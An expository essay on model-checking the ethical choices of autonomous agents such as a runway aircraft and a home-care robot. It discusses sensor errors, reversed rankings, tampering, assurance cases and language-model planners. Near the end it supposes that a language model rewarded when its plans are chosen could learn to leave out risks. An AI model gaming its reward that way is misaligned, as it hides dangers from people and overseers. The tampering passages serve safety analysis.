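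*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* checks ethical rules, rather than the agent's behaviour, for structural faults such as a rule that can never apply, two rules with contradictory conclusions, or a chain of rules that leads back to its starting point. This could catch some mistakes before a developer begins a long search of the state space. However, rules with none of these faults can still put a robot's safety before a person's.

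When neither a full search nor a proof is practical, developers can still check individual runs. *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) presents a framework that takes a recorded sequence of states and actions and tests each step against a set of rules. The check always finishes, but it covers only the sequences the developer supplies. A similar tool could use the logs from the NAO's ethical black box to check whether the robot picked the best of the five tasks each time, but it could not check choices in situations the robot had not yet met.

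## What a passed check establishes

When AJPF reports that a property holds, it has established the following:

```
on every run of the agent in the verification environment,
the property is true
```

If the agent is an Ethan program and the property covers the whole plan order, a passed check means that the agent never selects a plan while it has an untried one that ranks as more ethical, whatever inputs the environment supplies. The four formulas printed for the intruder scenario do not cover the whole order. The ranking depends on what the agent believes, which plans it has, how the planner annotated them and what the policy says. Dennis and Slavkovik include this limit when they write that a model checker can verify that a system's choices align with a code of ethics "based on the information that it has".

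The guarantee covers runs that no tester would think to try. But if the information is wrong, the agent can do serious harm without violating the property.

### How a verified agent can still do harm

In the earlier example, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Dennis and colleagues programmed the agent to assume that all is well until it believes that its brakes have failed completely. It won't form that belief if the sensor is dead or if the brakes have lost most but not all of their force. In either case, the agent follows its ordinary take-off route towards the aircraft crossing the runway. It never calls the planner or consults its ranks, so every formula about ethical concerns still holds.

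Sensors can also report dangers that don't exist. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the 2026 workshop report, describes a vehicle that sees a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. If the vehicle's agent swerved into a barrier to save the pedestrian, its choice would be correct given its beliefs. *Verifying autonomous systems* calls an agent in this position "innocent".

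The planner's annotations can be wrong in the same ways. Dennis and Slavkovik describe checks of Ethan programs in which a random component replaced the planner, so that AJPF considered every combination of concerns the component could attach to a plan. Passing such a check shows that the agent responds properly to any list of concerns, but not that the planner's list is accurate.

The planner may also fail to suggest the best plan. If it left out the left turn on the runway, the agent would have to choose between turning right, towards a member of staff, and continuing into the manned aircraft. The agent would turn right, and the property would still hold, because it compares only the plans the agent has.

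Even correct annotations can go out of date. In the intruder scenario, the agent calls the planner once and stores all three plans. If the left turn fails, the agent chooses between the other two using annotations the planner wrote before the turn. Both aircraft have moved since then, so returning to base may have become more dangerous. The check kept the annotations fixed, which assumes that the risks don't change while the agent works through its plans. A constrained environment adds more assumptions, any of which may be false.

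Rules can change when they are translated from an approved document into a program. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses ALMI, a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. One rule required it to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless that person did not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot could never have called for help in that case. A logical analysis of the rules revealed the problem, and the researchers changed the exception to apply only if the person was responsive.

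However, they write that the robot enforces the revised rule by blocking the call unless the person assents (or a more urgent rule applies). Read literally, that is the old rule. The sentence is probably just a loose summary, but a programmer who worked from it would bring back the fault, and rechecking the written rules would not reveal it.

### The reversed ranks

The program printed for the brake-failure example also contains a wrong ranking, which reverses the one in the paper's text. For example, the text gives damage to the aircraft itself rank 1 and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 4, while the program gives them ranks 4 and 1.

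| Plan | Ranks according to the text | Ranks according to the printed program |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Continue straight on | 4 | 1 |
| Order of preference | Left, right, straight on | Straight on, right, left |

Since a higher rank means a graver violation, an agent that ran the printed program would treat damage to itself as the worst outcome. Both turns risk that damage and continuing straight does not, so the agent would drive into the manned aircraft. If it could not continue, it would turn towards the member of staff, so its preferences would be in the reverse of the correct order.

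A developer who generated the properties from the same policy would not notice. For a collision with the manned aircraft, which now has the lowest rank, the formula would be:

```
[] (B(ua, concern(manned_aircraft))
     -> B(ua, others_violate([manned_aircraft, people, hardware, own_aircraft])))
```

The agent selects a plan that endangers the manned aircraft, and both untried plans endanger the agent's own aircraft, which is on the list, so the formula holds. A stronger formula that compared the plans rank by rank would also hold, because the agent has followed its policy.

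With the ranks from the text, the list would contain only the manned aircraft:

```
[] (B(ua, concern(manned_aircraft))
     -> B(ua, others_violate([manned_aircraft])))
```

This formula fails, since neither turn endangers the manned aircraft, and AJPF would return the run as a counterexample. A developer can get this protection by having someone write the ranks for the properties without copying them from the program. The developer could also use a scenario check, such as requiring that the agent never continue straight while the left turn is available. A pilot could supply that requirement without knowing whether a higher number means a better or worse choice.

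The real program probably did not have this fault, and the reversal is most likely a slip in preparing the abridged listing. The paper reports that the agent turned left, which it would not have done with the printed ranks, and the program printed for the intruder scenario numbers its concerns in the right direction. But Dennis and colleagues report formal checks only for the intruder scenario, so the paper offers no proof about the runway either way.

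### Acting for the right reasons

The researchers who developed these methods aim to show that an agent acts for the right reasons. They do not claim to prove that it always does the right thing. In workshop slides, Fisher says that they verify "what [the system] tries to do and why it decided to try", rather than what it does.

Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, divides trustworthiness into at least two parts, reliability and the intention to help people rather than harm them. Testing can provide much of the evidence for reliability. Intentions are harder to test, because a robot with bad priorities may behave well until an emergency forces it to choose. A BDI program records the agent's beliefs and goals explicitly, so a model checker can examine what the agent would try to do in emergencies that have never happened.

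A correct choice does not show that the agent made it for the right reason. The left turn comes first in the printed list of plans for the runway. Gwendolen selects the first applicable plan by default, so an interpreter that ignored the ethical ranks could also turn left.

To tell the two explanations apart, a developer has to change the risks and see whether the choice changes with them. If the member of staff were on the left and the right turn endangered only the runway lights and the aircraft, an agent that used its ranks would turn right, while one that took the first plan on the list would still turn left. Dennis and Slavkovik describe checking every combination of annotations, which covers this case and all the others like it.

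### Obedience and ethics

A critic might object that these checks verify obedience and have little to do with ethics, since an agent that faithfully followed a cruel policy would also pass them. Dennis and colleagues concede most of this. They write that their agent chooses its actions autonomously, but that people outside the system construct its concerns and its policy. Dennis and Fisher likewise say that the check of the NAO robot did not validate whether the robot's preferences matched what stakeholders valued.

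Dennis and Fisher also explain why they still think the work is worthwhile. They borrow James Moor's distinction between *explicitly ethical* systems, which consider right and wrong when they make decisions, and *full moral agents*, which can decide their own criteria for right and wrong. Their systems are the first kind, so whoever develops or deploys them is responsible for making sure that the reasoning is ethical. These people need a way to find out whether the machine does what they decided it should do.

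*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) argues that a person may have personal reasons to behave well, but a machine's reasons come from its designers, users and regulators. Each group needs assurance that the machine respects its concerns. Proof that the agent follows its policy gives them part of that assurance. It also helps to assign blame after an accident, because investigators can concentrate on the policy, the sensors and the planner.

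A more difficult objection is that no fixed ranking can represent a real dilemma. Ethan's policy can rank two violations as equally bad, but people facing a dilemma often don't know how to compare the two. The difference matters when the plans also differ in some minor way. Suppose both available plans endanger people, and one would also break a runway light. Ethan treats the danger to people as equal, so it always chooses the plan that spares the light, even if that plan endangers a busload of passengers and the other endangers one mechanic.

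A developer could add a separate concern for groups of people, but no one can anticipate every such case. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable set of circumstances. Charisi and colleagues write that a program can implement a general guideline only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. They consider symbolic rules best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the context.

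An aircraft on a runway fits that description better than a robot in a family home does. Calinescu and colleagues say that systems whose stakeholders can't agree on a ranking should not be deployed, and they regard cancelling such a project as a good outcome.

None of this helps, however, if the agent's only way to refuse to choose is to let the aircraft keep rolling. In an emergency that its designers did not foresee, the agent will use whatever ranking it has. A human pilot would be in much the same position, but would be much better at recognizing when the rules no longer make sense.

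### Errors that change the choice

Choosing between plans may be easier than working out what each plan would do. Once people know that a left turn would break some lights and a right turn would hit a person, most could choose without a formal method. Dennis and Slavkovik acknowledge that research on machine ethics generally assumes that detailed information about a situation will be available, and that few papers state this assumption. Arkin's group was an exception, stating that its governor depended on accurate identification of targets "despite the fog of war". Dennis and Slavkovik call for research on "ethical situation awareness", which would help a machine recognise what is at stake.

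Verifying the choice doesn't solve this problem, but it can show which perception errors matter. On the runway, the planner has to say whether each of three plans risks each of four concerns, so it can make twelve different single errors. Eight of them would leave the agent turning left. The other four would change its decision:

| The planner's error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Misses the person on the right | Turns right, towards the person |
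| Misses the manned aircraft ahead | Continues into the aircraft |
| Reports a person on the left who isn't there | Turns right, towards the real person |
| Reports a manned aircraft on the left that isn't there | Turns right, towards the real person |

Testers can concentrate on these four. The last two may be surprising, because detecting too many people seems safe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* makes a similar point about road signs. Mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign is far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign, so an overall error rate is a poor measure of the danger.

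Predictions are harder to test than sensor reports because the planner must predict what would happen on routes that the aircraft never takes. A developer can fly a simulated aircraft along every route and compare the results with the annotations. But the simulator may have the same errors as the planner, especially if the same team built both.

### Turning the system against people

A machine that can work out how to protect people already has most of the capabilities needed to hurt them. The consequence engine from the e-puck work keeps the actions with the lowest total harm to humans. If someone reversed that comparison, it would keep the actions with the highest. The robot would then drive into a person standing safely beside the hole, because that is the only action that hurts them. The printed runway program shows that reversing Ethan's ranks would have a similar effect.

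Charisi and colleagues warn that people can build AI systems to behave unethically or induce well-designed ones to misbehave. The runway agent is vulnerable to both, since an attacker could change its ranks or send the unchanged program a false report of a person on the left.

Removing the ethical reasoning would not remove the danger, because a robot has to know where people are to avoid them. Model checking can also expose some tampering, since an agent with reversed ranks fails the properties written from the original policy. But AJPF checks a program before it goes into service, so the operator must make sure that the program on the aircraft is still the one that passed. A digital signature could detect a change to the program or its ranks, but not a false report, which the agent would process as its designers intended.

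### What a certifier can do with the result

A regulator has to judge the whole aircraft, and a proof about its agent can support only part of that judgement. Engineers often set out the rest in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to evidence. *Verifying autonomous systems* proposes different kinds of evidence for different layers: formal verification for the agent's decisions, mathematical analysis and simulated tests for the controllers, and real-world tests for the hardware. For the aircraft with failed brakes, the argument might look like this:

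| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent learns that the brakes have failed | Tests on real brakes and sensors, including partial failures |
| The planner finds the available routes and lists their risks | Simulated runways with known obstacles |
| The agent selects the least unethical plan it has | Model checking |
| The aircraft follows the selected route | Analysis of the controller, simulation and ground trials |
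| Conditions in service match the assumptions | Runtime monitoring |

If any claim is false, the aircraft may hit someone even if the other four are true. Model checking can settle the third claim almost completely, though the computation required rises steeply with the number of plans. Evidence for the other four will usually be incomplete, since no one can test every runway or every way a sensor might fail.

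The methods can also correct one another. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris, for which researchers wrote 20 requirements. They verified parts of the system with Dafny, then used runtime monitors in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. In the physical tests, some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware. In another project, on a robot that hands table legs to a person, researchers used the results from each of three methods (formal verification, simulation and experiments) to improve the models and requirements used in the others.

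The workshop's participants do not know how to combine such evidence into a single level of confidence. They also ask whether different methods applied to the same system verify the same property. For the Safe-ROS inspection robot, the proof was about the agent's belief that the robot had stopped, while the laboratory tests examined the robot itself, so an assurance case would need a further argument to connect the proof to the tests.

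Regulators may also want properties that AJPF can't express. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser 2014), Fisher said a realistic requirement might be that when someone asks a robot a question, there is at least an 80 per cent chance that it believes it has received the request and intends to reply within 30 seconds. This requirement combines belief, intention, probability and time, and Fisher said researchers had not yet studied such combinations in great detail.

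Other tools can handle some of these requirements separately. Calinescu and colleagues describe a checker for rules with deadlines and apply it to a version of ALMI that was allowed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker found a run in which a person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help after five minutes, although the rule's limit was four. This checker works on a diagram-based model of the robot, and other tools can then generate the robot's code from the verified model.

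An inspector may want to question the agent as well as read a proof. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a robot for a nuclear waste store that could explain why it can't go to a certain place. It would try out the instruction internally and might answer that the place is too close to a storage drum. Their earlier principles, written with representatives of Britain's nuclear regulator, recommend that autonomous components be as transparent and verifiable as possible. Questioning the robot covers only what the inspector thinks to ask, but it lets someone who can't read temporal logic check whether the rules mean what they expected.

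Certification also has to deal with changes after the system enters service. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (2024) argues that at least part of the verification should happen while an agent is running, and develops methods for agents to check themselves. ALMI's rules can act as guardrails separate from the rest of its software, so if a hospital changes its emergency procedure, the developers can revise the rules without retraining the whole system. The old proof doesn't cover the new rules, though, so someone has to run the check again.

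The workshop report names ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEEE 7009 for fail-safe autonomous systems as standards that offer initial guidance, but it concludes that existing standards are poorly suited to systems that learn and adapt. Its timetable puts reusable patterns for assurance cases 10 to 20 years away and broad acceptance by regulators more than 20 years away.

### Plans from learned components

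Machine learning makes the boundary between the agent and its planner more important. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reports that researchers now propose dozens of frameworks a year that combine machine learning with BDI agents. Learned models, including language models, can supply an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions or actions.

Many of these designs don't keep the parts separate. Agiollo and Omicini criticise a tendency to treat beliefs and intentions as unnecessary once a powerful model can produce the behaviour directly. If a language model interprets the scene, suggests the options and chooses between them, the system may work well, but it contains no small program that AJPF could check.

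The alternative is to treat the language model like Ethan's planner, which suggests plans but leaves the choice to a verified agent. Fisher described this arrangement to Muehlhauser in 2014, before language models could plausibly suggest the plans. He also wanted to keep the agent as small as possible, because verifying a very large one would probably be infeasible. If AJPF has checked the agent with every combination of annotations on a given number of plans, the result applies whether those plans come from a route planner, a language model or a person.

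The agent still depends on the annotations being correct, and the way it selects plans makes errors in them more dangerous. Leaving a concern out of the annotations can only improve a plan's rank, so the agent tends to favor plans whose risks were overlooked.

Suppose a model's output includes the left turn, with its risks correctly listed, and several routes like the right turn, each of which endangers a person and the aircraft. Each of those dangerous routes has an independent 5 per cent chance of being listed without the risk to the person. With one such route, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of driving towards someone. With three, the chance is 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³), and with ten it is 40 per cent. Each added route is another chance for a dangerous plan to look safe, even though more options would normally help a decision-maker.

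The errors may not be independent. If the model fails to detect the person, it will leave them out of every annotation, and the risk stays at 5 per cent however many routes it suggests. Training could make omissions more likely if it rewarded the model whenever the agent selected its plans, because the model could then earn more reward by listing fewer concerns.

The plan's steps also matter, because a Gwendolen plan can add and delete beliefs as well as move the aircraft. Ethan uses beliefs about the phase of flight to decide which ethical policy applies, so a generated plan that deleted the belief "lining up for take-off" could switch off the runway policy before the agent made its next choice. Each emergency plan that Dennis and colleagues print contains only one step, an instruction to follow a named route. A developer could require a language model's plans to take the same form and reject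 any that didn't. AJPF could then check the agent with every permitted kind of step.

It would also help to have a different component annotate the plans, as the NAO robot already does by dividing the work between its planner and its simulator. A cautious developer could use two annotators and count any concern that either listed. If each independently missed the person 5 per cent of the time, both would miss the person only once in 400 cases, though two annotators that rely on the same camera may miss the same person. Using two would also produce more false alarms, and on the runway, wrongly reporting a person on the left is enough to send the aircraft towards the real one.
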